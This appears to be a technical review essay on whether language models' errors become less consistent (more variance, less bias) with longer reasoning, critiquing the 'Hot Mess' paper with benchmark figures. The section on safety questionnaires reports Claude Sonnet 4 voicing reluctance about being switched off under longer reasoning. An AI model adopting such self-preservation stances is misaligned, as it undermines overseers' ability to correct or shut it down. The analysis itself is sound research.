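| 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
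| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that guesses at random has a variance share of 0.93 under KL, close to that of a model that is nearly always right. In the second-to-last row, most of the error under KL is variance, even though no retry would succeed.

### Which questions dominate the pooled share

The pooled share gives the most weight to the questions with the largest errors, so improving a model can raise or lower the share, depending on which questions it gets better at.

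If a model has a pass rate of 0.9 on each of nine pass/fail tasks and never passes a tenth, the total error is 1.9 and the variance is 0.81, so the pooled variance share is 0.43. If the pass rate on the nine easier tasks rises to 0.99, the variance share on each of them rises, but the pooled share falls to 0.08 because the tenth task now accounts for almost all the error. If instead only the tenth task's pass rate rises, to 0.5, the pooled share rises to 0.76.

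Faulty questions can have a large effect on the variance share for the same reason. A model with a 99% pass rate on each of 100 tasks has a share of 0.99. If broken tests make five of those tasks impossible to pass, its share falls to 0.16. A low share for a very accurate model may therefore reflect a few defects in the benchmark, and a difference in share between two benchmarks may partly reflect how many defects each contains.

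Published data show how strongly accuracy can affect comparisons between models. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) of agents' scores. This is the part of the variance in scores that comes from differences between questions instead of differences between runs on one question. An ICC of 1 means that the agent always passes or always fails each question. If $\mu$ is the average accuracy, the total variance of pass/fail scores is $\mu(1-\mu)$, and the part from repeated runs is $(1-\text{ICC})\,\mu(1-\mu)$. Dividing this by the error, $1-\mu$, gives

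$$\text{variance share}=\mu\,(1-\text{ICC})$$

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. They ran each question 64 times. The variance shares below are calculated from the team's accuracy and ICC figures.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o: accuracy | ICC | Variance share | GPT-5: accuracy | ICC | Variance share |
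|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.10 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.08 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.05 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.16 |

At every level, GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o according to the ICC but also has a higher variance share. On level 1, its variance is about 0.05, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4o. But its error is only half as large as GPT-4o's, so variance makes up more of its error.

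The same pattern appears on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. The team ran eight models or model configurations on 50 questions. The variance share, calculated in the same way, ranges from 0.11 for GPT-4o without search (38% accuracy) to 0.39 for GPT-5 with search (77%). The eight rank in almost the same order by accuracy and by variance share, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. Accuracy does not fully explain the differences in variance share, since GPT-5 also had the lowest ICC of the eight on this test.

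### Is a rising share on harder tasks trivial?

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called the main finding of Hägele and colleagues "trivially obvious". The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on complex tasks, and that there is no reason to expect coherent misalignment to increase with complexity. If mistakes are variance and misalignment is bias, the variance share must rise with complexity.

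The arithmetic is right if the bias stays the same. With a bias of 0.1, the variance share rises from 0.50 to 0.75 when variance rises from 0.1 to 0.3. But the argument's premise that mistakes are variance is wrong, because a mistake that a model repeats on most attempts counts mainly as bias, whatever caused it. When the pass rate on a task drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the error grows 5-fold and the bias 25-fold, so the variance share falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

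Lower accuracy also lowers the ceiling on the pooled share, because the ICC formula implies that the variance share for a set of pass/fail tasks cannot exceed average accuracy. The share equals average accuracy only when every task has the same pass rate, and it is zero when the model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy on GAIA level 3 was 6.6%, so its share there had to be below its level 1 share of 0.10. GPT-5's accuracy also fell between these levels, lowering its ceiling from 0.62 to 0.44, but its share rose from 0.14 to 0.16. Level 3 has only 26 questions, so the rise could be due to chance.

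For letter answers to four-option questions, the Brier share is at most $(1+2\mu)/3$, which is 0.93 at an accuracy of 90% and 0.67 at 50%. The KL share has no comparable limit until accuracy falls below 25%. As questions become harder, the KL share falls if the model becomes confidently wrong, and it can rise if the model begins to guess between several options.

The variance share also need not rise on hard questions when models state probabilities. If a model assigns 25% to every option in every sample, all of its error is bias.

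A higher share on harder tasks is therefore a real finding about how errors are distributed, but it has several possible explanations. Suppose a model always passes 96 of 100 easy tasks and always fails the other four, perhaps because of a misconception or a faulty test. It passes each of 100 hard tasks half the time. The share is 0 on the easy tasks and 0.5 on the hard ones. Variance is higher on the hard tasks, but part of the difference in share comes from the consistent errors on the easy ones.

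Hägele and colleagues found that bias was not constant. On GPQA, both bias and variance were higher for questions on which models reasoned longer, but variance increased more steeply, so its share of the error rose. The increase in variance did not guarantee this, because bias also increased.

Another commenter agreed that it was unsurprising for the variance share to rise with task difficulty, but suggested that a rise with model size might be surprising. On a single pass/fail task, however, the share falls as the task becomes harder for a given model and rises as the model gets better at the task. For a whole test, the result also depends on which tasks the model gets better at, as in the ten-task example.

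### Separating arithmetic from behavior

The simplest control is to report bias, variance and accuracy alongside the share, which shows whether a higher share comes from more variance or less bias. For pass/fail tasks, one can also divide the share by the average accuracy, which is the maximum possible share. The result is 1 − ICC, the variance as a fraction of the maximum possible at that accuracy.

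The ICC also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. A model that passes every question 90% of the time has an ICC of zero, and so does a model that passes every question 50% of the time. Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low value can come from inconsistent behavior or from questions that are too similar in difficulty.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, use the same kind of ratio to judge whether benchmark scores are reliable. They also count the tasks on which five runs do not all end in the same band (pass, partial or fail). The share of such tasks ranged from 18% to 46% across the five agent configurations they tested on 108 professional tasks. Such counts depend on accuracy too. If each run can only pass or fail, a task with a pass rate of 0.9 has a 41% chance of a mixed result in five runs,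 compared with 5% for a pass rate of 0.99.

A third option is to divide the variance by a constant. The "outcome consistency" score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks. This equals 1 minus the variance divided by 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail task can have. If a model's pass rate on a single task rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, its score rises from 0 to 0.64 and then to 0.96. By this measure, unlike "incoherence", the model becomes more consistent as it improves.

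Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability measures as independent of raw accuracy, but this one partly depends on it. At an average accuracy of 95% it cannot be lower than 0.81, and an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. On GAIA level 3, the figures from Mustahsan and colleagues imply a score of about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. This is the opposite of the ICC ranking, and GPT-4o scores higher because it fails so regularly.

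Comparing groups with the same accuracy avoids much of this difficulty. Hägele and colleagues divide the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. Both halves then contain the same questions and have similar average accuracy. If accuracy were also equal on each question, the pass/fail share would be the same in both halves, and any difference in the Brier share would come from how the wrong answers scatter.

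Equal average accuracy is a weaker condition, however. Suppose the shorter attempts always pass one task and always fail another, while the longer attempts pass each task half the time. Both groups are 50% accurate, but their variance shares are 0 and 0.5. This is a real difference in consistency, but it reflects how often the model repeats a success as well as how it fails. For letter answers, reporting the two terms of the Brier share separately would show whether retries more often give the correct answer or just a different wrong one.

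Even if accuracy matched perfectly, the cause of the difference would remain unclear. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one. If so, longer attempts would spread over more answers because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

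## Questions sorted by how long models reason

When models reason for longer, their errors tend to vary more from sample to sample. Hägele and colleagues say their "most robust finding" is that variance dominates error on long tasks. In both science questions and safety questionnaires, they compared questions that prompt long reasoning with those that prompt short reasoning. For science questions, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question.

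### Long and short questions in GPQA

For each model, the team averaged the reasoning length over all samples of each GPQA question, sorted the questions by this average and split them into groups of equal size. They then computed one variance share per group. They measured reasoning length as the number of tokens in the whole output, nearly all of which is reasoning because the answer is only a letter or four probabilities.

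The variance share rose with reasoning length for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The rise was steeper in some model families than in others, but the paper shows it only in graphs, without stating values. Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same variance share at a given length, and it rose at nearly the same rate, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly. This similarity is notable because accuracy can strongly affect the variance share.

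The share rose even though the three frontier models could express doubt through probabilities instead of changing their answers, so their stated probabilities must have varied between samples. One reason may be that a model has usually settled on an answer by the time it finishes reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a study by Bahuguna in which samples that disagreed with the majority were as committed to their answers as those that agreed.

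Hägele and colleagues also sorted questions by how often the word "Wait" appeared relative to the length of the reasoning. Models often write "Wait" when they stop to reconsider, so its frequency is a rough measure of backtracking. On GPQA, they found no clear relation between this frequency and the variance share. On MMLU, the variance share rose with the frequency in Qwen3 models of all sizes. So the length result on GPQA does not simply reflect how often models backtrack, at least by this rough measure.

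### Safety questionnaires

Model-Written Evals includes questions about risks from advanced AI, and the team used the human-written ones. The questions cover, for example, whether a model wants to survive or would accept changes to its training objectives. In the multiple-choice version, the target is the option labelled as aligned. A model that always chooses the answer that it would resist being switched off therefore has a large bias. These questions are more relevant to the debate about goals than science questions are, although they only measure what a model reports about itself.

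The variance share again rose with reasoning length. The paper's main graph shows the questions on survival instinct, and an appendix shows more question sets, some of them noisier. The team left out sets without a noticeable trend, so the graphs do not show how common a rising share is across the whole collection. The share rose in every set that remained. If the team would also have kept sets with a clear fall, this is evidence that the rises are not just noise, since noise alone should have produced some falls.

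On a question with two options, the Brier variance share equals the frequency of the aligned answer, as on a pass/fail task. (The KL share is already 0.95 when the two answers are equally frequent.) A lower Brier share on quickly answered questions therefore means that a model that departs from the aligned answer is more likely to do so again on a retry than on questions it reasons about for longer. If any of these answers reflect a settled attitude, the quick ones are more likely to.

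The paper illustrates high variance with a question about being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every sample. The team chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so the response is not typical.

A model may also alternate in this way because it has no preference. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that even a perfectly coherent model can give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or the model is indifferent between the options. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4o had to choose which country's citizens to save. It picked each country with a certain probability, which looked like unstable values. When other researchers added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison.

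To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either have high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question, let it answer freely, and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the answers into positions, counting two positions as different only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. OpenAI and Anthropic models, including recent ones, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The test is deliberately lenient, and Graham and colleagues do not claim that it proves the models are coherent. But the results suggest that some of the scatter on forced-choice questionnaires comes from the questions.

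When Hägele and colleagues used the open-ended version of the questionnaire, the embedded answers also usually varied more with longer reasoning. The graphs cover all the question sets this time, including the few exceptions, so selection is less of a concern. For each set, the team fitted a straight line to the logarithms of length and variance. A slope of 0.5 would mean that four times as much reasoning goes with twice the variance.

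Questions that a model answers almost identically each time strongly influence a fit like this, because the logarithm of a very small variance lies far below the others. The graphs cut off at a variance of 0.0001, but the fits include the points below that. If models reason only briefly about such questions, a few of these questions could make the line noticeably steeper. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than its slope.

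### Longer reasoning marks harder questions

For both the frontier models and Qwen3, accuracy on GPQA fell as average reasoning length rose. Sorting questions by reasoning length therefore also sorts them by difficulty, and the rising variance share may have more to do with difficulty than with length. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it "perhaps unsurprising" that errors are less consistent on more complex tasks, but they still consider the observation important.

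Other studies have found the same link between length and failure. In *U-Space* (2026), which pooled three models, the median reasoning behind wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as that behind right answers, depending on the benchmark. The two distributions overlapped a lot, so length is only a weak guide to whether a particular answer is wrong. Althoubi cites Devic and colleagues, who found that in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from a reasoning model, the correct one has the shorter reasoning 62% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

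On some tasks, however, longer reasoning doesn't mean a question is harder. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) sorted each model's responses into quarters by length. Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, of 0.50 in the quarter with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 in the quarter with the longest. Most other models also scored slightly higher in the longest quarter. A long text with many causal relationships may take more work without being harder to get right. Sorting by length would therefore mean something different on a test like this than on GPQA.

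Even on GPQA, reasoning length does not follow human judgments of difficulty. The benchmark includes difficulty labels from people, and the models reasoned for about equally long in the three hardest categories. But the lengths correlated positively between models, including models from different companies, so average length is partly a property of the question, and the variance share may be too. The questions that most models reason about for a long time may be difficult for models in particular, since accuracy falls with length, or their solutions may need more steps. The human labels mostly don't capture this difference between questions.

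Errors in the answer key could exaggerate the trend. If the key is wrong and a model repeatedly gives the true answer, its answers look like bias. Models make few real errors on easy questions, so a handful of faulty keys could account for much of the error in the group with the shortest reasoning and lower its variance share. The same number of faulty keys would matter less among hard questions, where models make many more real errors. To measure this effect, researchers could remove the questions on which several strong models consistently give the same "wrong" answer, then check those questions by hand.

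### Long and short attempts at the same question

Hägele and colleagues divided each GPQA question's samples at their median length, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot cause a gap between the shorter and longer halves.

The variance share was substantially higher in the longer half, both for the frontier models and for Qwen3, though average accuracy was nearly the same in both halves. The difference in variance share between the halves was also much larger than the change the team got by altering the models' reasoning budgets. The team calls the long attempts "natural overthinking", a term that suggests the extra reasoning causes the higher variance share.

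The gap is unlikely to come from small samples, because both halves have the same number of samples per question. It could more plausibly come from the prompts, which began with different example questions in different samples. Some sets of examples may have led a model to reason for longer, so the two halves may differ in their prompts as well as in their length. A set that confuses the model, for instance, could both lengthen its reasoning and scatter its answers. Splitting the samples within a single set of examples would rule this out, but three samples per set are too few to do that.

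The two halves have similar accuracy only when averaged over questions, and length affects accuracy more on some questions than on others. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured the length of each attempt relative to the correct attempts at the same question. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on easy questions and stayed low on the hardest. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest for attempts near the average length of a correct one, or slightly shorter, and was lower for attempts much longer or shorter than that.

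This pattern could produce two halves with equal accuracy but different kinds of failure. The shorter half would contain medium-length successes and very short failures, while the longer half would contain successes and very long failures. A very short failure may come from jumping to an obvious wrong answer, which the model would do the same way each time. A very long one may come from getting lost, which can happen in many ways. The variance share would then be higher in the longer half because its failures are of a different kind, not because each additional token gradually raises it.

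The two halves are also not always equally accurate. *Re²* (2026) drew 128 responses to each problem and found that shorter ones were typically more likely to be correct. On a test like that, a median split would compare a more accurate group with a less accurate one, and the accuracy difference would directly affect the variance share.

### Two other explanations for the split

One explanation, suggested by the LessWrong critic, is that long chains of reasoning can justify more of the answer options than short ones, whichever model is answering. For example, recalling a formula and inserting the numbers leads to one result, but a long derivation may involve several approximations, and different choices can plausibly lead to any of the four options. Anyone who reasoned at length about such a question would therefore give more varied answers. The median split can't rule this out, because it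 compares short and long chains on these same questions.

Some evidence suggests that the effect of reasoning length depends on the question. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), telling models to reason longer reduced how often they recognized that a question had no determinate answer, from 77.1% to 62.1%. Accuracy hardly changed on control questions that had an answer. This supports the critic's general point, although the study measured accuracy and not the variety of answers.

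Althoubi's results are harder to reconcile with the critic's explanation. If more reasoning simply made more options defensible, two wrong answers to the same question should match less often when a model reasons. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and found the opposite. On the 198-question GPQA-Diamond subset, switching reasoning on raised the match rate from 65% to 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 61% to 74% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But switching reasoning on is different from making it longer, so the critic's explanation could still hold among attempts that all involve some reasoning.

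The other explanation is that uncertainty causes both the length and the scatter. When a model recognizes a question, it quickly gives its usual answer. Otherwise, it tries several approaches and eventually picks one.

Chance can make the same model certain in one attempt and uncertain in another. Suppose the correct answer to a question is B. In half the attempts, the model finds a familiar but mistaken argument early, writes a short response and answers C. In the other half, it misses that argument, reasons at length and answers A, C or D equally often. Accuracy is zero in both halves. The Brier variance share is 0 in the shorter half and 0.33 in the longer half, although reasoning length had no effect on any answer.

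*Re²* contains direct evidence for a common cause of this kind. It compared responses of different lengths to the same problem and found that the longer ones typically followed a serious early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach or overanalyzing the problem's assumptions. The models rarely recovered, no matter how many more tokens they wrote. The early mistake led to both the extra length and the failure. These results don't show whether a model makes the same mistake each time, so they leave open whether such mistakes also make the final answers more varied.

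Which explanation is right matters less for a forecast than for a claim about how models work. On LessWrong, Sohl-Dickstein used the correlation to argue that smarter models' errors will become less consistent as the models take on longer tasks. This could be true even if the tasks themselves cause the correlation, but only if the correlation holds for new models and tasks. The cause affects whether it will. If reasoning adds randomness at every step, longer tasks should generally produce more varied errors. If uncertainty is the cause, a better model will be certain about many questions that now take a long time, and the pattern will move to questions that are hard for that model.

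### An experiment that could decide

The deciding experiment would assign the length of reasoning at random instead of letting the model determine it. Researchers could interrupt a model's attempt at a fixed early point and, from that point, draw one set of answers immediately and another after a randomly assigned amount of further reasoning. They would also need some questions on which a long argument can support only one option and others on which it can support several. Independent experts could sort the questions by trying to write a convincing case for each option.

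| Explanation | Answers drawn at the early point | Effect of assigned further reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Each step of reasoning adds randomness | About equally varied, whether the attempt would have been short or long | Answers become more varied on both kinds of questions |
| Long chains can justify more options | About equally varied | Answers become more varied only where several options are defensible, and in most models |
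| Uncertainty causes length and scatter | Already more varied in attempts that would have been long | Little change, or less variety if the reasoning resolves the uncertainty |

More than one of the explanations could be true, so the size of each effect matters as much as whether it exists. The experiment also has to separate the effect of length from that of content, since longer reasoning adds new arguments as well as tokens. To test measures of uncertainty, *U-Space* held the question and the answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning between them without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Using the same method but letting the model choose its answer would show whether extra tokens alone make its answers vary more.

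### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the length-sorted analysis on models released in 2026, so the results on GPQA and the questionnaires still cover only models from the summer of 2025. The nearest test on a newer model is in *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines whether models' own values influence their numerical estimates. "Bias" there means a shift toward the side of a threshold that the model's values favor. *Value Leakage* divides each model's attempts into five groups by reasoning length. In Claude Opus 4.7, attempts with longer reasoning tended to be less biased on 8 of 9 questions, and most other models, though not the Qwen models, showed a similar but usually weaker pattern.

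Longer attempts were less biased, which fits the findings of Hägele and colleagues. However, the variance share also depends on the variance, and the two studies measure bias differently. *Value Leakage* also warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. Models reasoned for longer, and made more separate estimates, when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of the threshold. The first estimate therefore influenced how long they reasoned, and the median split on GPQA has the same problem.

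*Latent Coherence* separates noise from persistent error in still newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It compares a model's direct probability estimate with the one implied by its other estimates. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest gaps, averaging 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Noise made up more than half of the variance in these gaps in every model tested, and the persistent part was largest in DeepSeek's model, at 44%. The gaps also tended to be larger where the models' answers were less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. These results measure how consistent the models' probability judgments are, not how much of their error is variance, but sorting the same answers by reasoning length would be a useful test of whether the 2025 pattern still holds.

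## Experiments that make models reason longer

Researchers can test whether extra reasoning itself causes errors by asking for more of it in the prompt, raising the reasoning budget (a setting or instruction for how long the model may or should reason), or preventing the model from ending its reasoning. Extra reasoning improves accuracy on many tasks but lowers it on some, and researchers call this drop inverse scaling.

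Lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether the added errors are bias or variance. Suppose a model passes 100 tasks every time, and more reasoning lowers its accuracy to 87%. If it now fails each task in 13% of attempts, its variance share is 0.87. If it fails the same 13 tasks in every attempt, its variance share is zero.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out when longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the openly available Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Four members of this team (Gema, Hägele, Sleight and Perez) later wrote *The Hot Mess of AI* with Sohl-Dickstein.

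In one design, the team set the reasoning budget. It told Claude and the open models in the prompt that they must use all of a specified number of tokens, and it used the built-in low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's models. All the models wrote more with larger budgets, though not in proportion. The team ran each question three times per budget.

In the other design, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget. The team drew five answers per question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy at each rank, from the shortest answers to the longest. Like the median split on GPQA, this keeps the questions the same but lets the model determine the length.

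| Task | Effect of a larger assigned budget | Longer attempts at the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with math distractors | Claude models less accurate, o3 and o3-mini flat, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B more accurate | Claude models, open models and o4-mini less accurate, o3 and o3-mini nearly flat |
| Counting with Python distractors | Claude models less accurate, OpenAI models more accurate, open models mixed | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 less accurate, most others flat or noisy |
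| Predicting grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 less accurate, Qwen3-32B more accurate, others noisy | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini less accurate, others mostly flat or noisy |
| Predicting grades, with examples | Flat except for o3-mini, which got worse | Flat except for o3-mini, which got worse |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini more accurate overall, others noisy or flat | All nine models less accurate |

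A typical counting question says that you have an apple and an orange, then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Between the statement and the question, the team inserted one to five distractors, which were either sentences with probabilities and other numbers or snippets of Python code. With math distractors, the models were almost perfect when they did little or no reasoning. In both designs, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on this version fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With Python distractors, larger reasoning budgets lowered its accuracy to about 80%.

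DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped the most. With five math distractors, it was right in 70% of its shortest attempts and only 30% of its longest. On at least 40% of these questions, then, its shortest attempt was right and its longest was wrong, so some of its error must be variance. But the distractors might mislead R1 in the same way whenever it reasons at length, in which case only the length varies by chance. Assigning R1 a larger reasoning budget did not produce a comparable drop.

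Gema and colleagues report only accuracy, so Opus 4's decline under assigned reasoning budgets could come from either bias or variance. Three runs per question are enough to estimate how much of the error is variance, by counting how often another run with the same budget succeeds where the first one failed.

The models' reasoning suggests a systematic cause. They often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Another version of the experiment used trivial questions worded to resemble famous paradoxes. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models treated this as the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution. Adding distractors to these questions made o3 more accurate, apparently because they hid the resemblance.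 Distractors about unrelated subjects, such as philosophy or cognitive biases, lowered accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. So the errors depend on specific features of the question, although a model might still be misled by them in only some of its attempts.

The grades task gives better evidence of added bias. The models predicted students' grades on a scale from 0 to 10 from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. As Opus 4's budget grew, its predictions followed study time less closely and depended more on sleep and stress. Pure noise would have weakened the predictions' correlation with every feature, so the average prediction must have shifted too. The attempts may also have varied more, for example if only some relied on sleep. Showing the models 8 or 16 other students with their grades stopped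 the decline in every model except o3-mini.

The logic puzzles ask a model to work out a grid of people and properties from verbal clues. All nine models were less accurate when they naturally reasoned for longer, but the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall when assigned larger budgets. The two Claude 4 models also had a dip in accuracy at intermediate lengths. These models may reason for longer when an attempt is already going badly. That is more likely than the extra reasoning being harmful in itself, since assigning more of it should then have lowered accuracy too. In the shortest attempts, models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tested many hypotheses and kept doubting earlier deductions. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models' approaches vary a lot between attempts, but they did not measure whether the final answers varied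 too.

All of these tasks were chosen because they might show a decline, so they cannot be used to estimate how common declines are. On four standard sets of grade-school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 barely changed with the reasoning budget, even though one set contains irrelevant information. However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on these problems, and their accuracy might still have fallen if they had reasoned for much longer. On nine other tasks, where earlier research had found that larger models did worse, more reasoning mostly helped or made no difference.

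### Stated attitudes to being switched off

Gema and colleagues also assigned reasoning budgets on 15 sets of safety questions from Model-Written Evals. On the questions about survival, Sonnet 4's rate of aligned answers, such as accepting being unplugged, fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The rate for o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and the rate for R1 stayed at about 71–72%. The team highlighted this set because it had a clear trend, while most of the other sets had flat or noisy results.

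Without reasoning, Sonnet 4's answers tended to dismiss the question by denying any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, its answers often expressed reluctance about being switched off, but also questioned whether this preference was real or simulated. Like the other questionnaire results, these answers show only what the model reports about itself.

The change in Sonnet 4's answers could be mostly bias or mostly variance, depending on how it is distributed over the questions. If the aligned answer is equally frequent on every question, its fall from 60% to 47% raises the bias from 0.16 to 0.28 and the variance only from 0.24 to 0.25. But suppose that Sonnet 4 initially always gives the aligned answer to 60% of the questions and never to the rest. If longer reasoning makes it stop giving that answer 22% of the time in the first group, the overall frequency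 also falls to 47%, but the bias rises only from 0.40 to 0.43 while the variance rises from 0 to 0.10. The first case would look more like a settled attitude that emerges with reasoning, and the second more like occasional lapses.

### Forcing a model to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, lengthened reasoning by blocking the marker that ends it and inserting the word "Wait" whenever a model began to end its reasoning. They tested three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek R1.

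On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. It then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell in the other models and on harder math problems.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the whole curve by growing variance. In their simple model, answers lie on a line and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The reward for an answer is a bell curve of width $w$ around the best answer. If $d$ is the distance from the average answer to the best one, then

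$$\text{expected reward}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(w^2+\sigma^2)}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(w^2+\sigma^2)}\right)$$

In the terms used so far, $d^2$ is the bias and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The table shows the effect of increasing the variance when $w=1$.

| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Reward if the average answer is off by 3 | Variance share if it is off by 3 | Reward if the average answer is right |
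|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.31 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.50 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.74 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.92 | 0.040 |

When the average answer is off by 3, answers with no spread all miss by 3. More spread brings some of them close to the target, but too much scatters most of them far away. The average reward is highest when $\sigma^2=d^2-w^2$, which is 8 here. If the average answer is within $w$ of the target, more variance only lowers the average reward. Average squared error, by contrast, rises with variance wherever the average answer lies. The reward can rise with variance because a bell curve gives all large misses about the same low reward, so a model that is reliably far off loses little when its answers spread out.

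Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains in accuracy are largely an illusion caused by randomness, not better reasoning. This is doubtful for GSM8K, where the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3%, eliminating more than a quarter of its failures. Answers to these problems are numbers, and a near miss counts as wrong, so random variation would seldom produce the right one. The extra reasoning probably corrected some real mistakes.

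Their evidence for growing variance is a rise in the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of spread that is zero when all answers are the same. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.2% with normal reasoning, rose briefly by 1.5 points, and then fell to 78.3%.

These entropies are too high to reflect only differences between final answers. If 78.3% of answers are correct, an average entropy of 3.0 would require about 90,000 different wrong answers per problem, or over 1,000 if the team used base-2 logarithms. Much of the entropy probably comes from different wordings of the same answer.

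The team also sampled these answers after a fixed chain of reasoning. The entropy therefore measures how undecided the model is at the end of one chain, while the variance share is computed across attempts that each have their own chain. If every chain leaves the model certain of its answer but different chains lead to different answers, the entropy is zero and the variance is high. The results are evidence that these small models become less certain when forced to continue, but they do not show how much of the lost accuracy comes from variance.

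Bias can produce the same rise and fall in accuracy. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which each reasoning step applies a learned rule to refine the answer. If pretraining was too weak, the rule contains a systematic error. Early steps still improve the answer, but repeating the rule many times amplifies the error until further steps make the answer worse. Better pretraining delays this point. An accuracy curve cannot distinguish this account from that of Ghosal and colleagues. The difference would appear across separate attempts, which would err in the same direction under this account and scatter under theirs.

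As an alternative to "Wait", Ghosal and colleagues propose parallel thinking, which divides the same number of tokens among many independent attempts and takes the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal attempt, while repeated "Wait" lowered it by 11.8 points. Voting helps only on problems where the most common answer is correct, so a gain this large means that over half of the model's original failures were on such problems. Those failures came from variance that was present before anyone made the model reason longer.

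### Larger budgets and the variance share

Hägele and colleagues changed the reasoning budget and measured bias and variance separately. On GPQA, they used the low, medium and high settings for o3-mini and o4-mini, and budgets from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for all models but Sonnet 4. Naturally long attempts had a higher variance share than short ones, and this difference was much larger than the effect of the budget.

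Larger reasoning budgets did not raise the variance share, which makes it less likely that reasoning adds randomness at every step. The result fits better with the idea that uncertainty makes a model both reason for longer and vary its answers. But the budget test is limited because the companies do not publish how their settings work. A larger budget may change how a model reasons, for example by making it check its work more, as well as how long it reasons.

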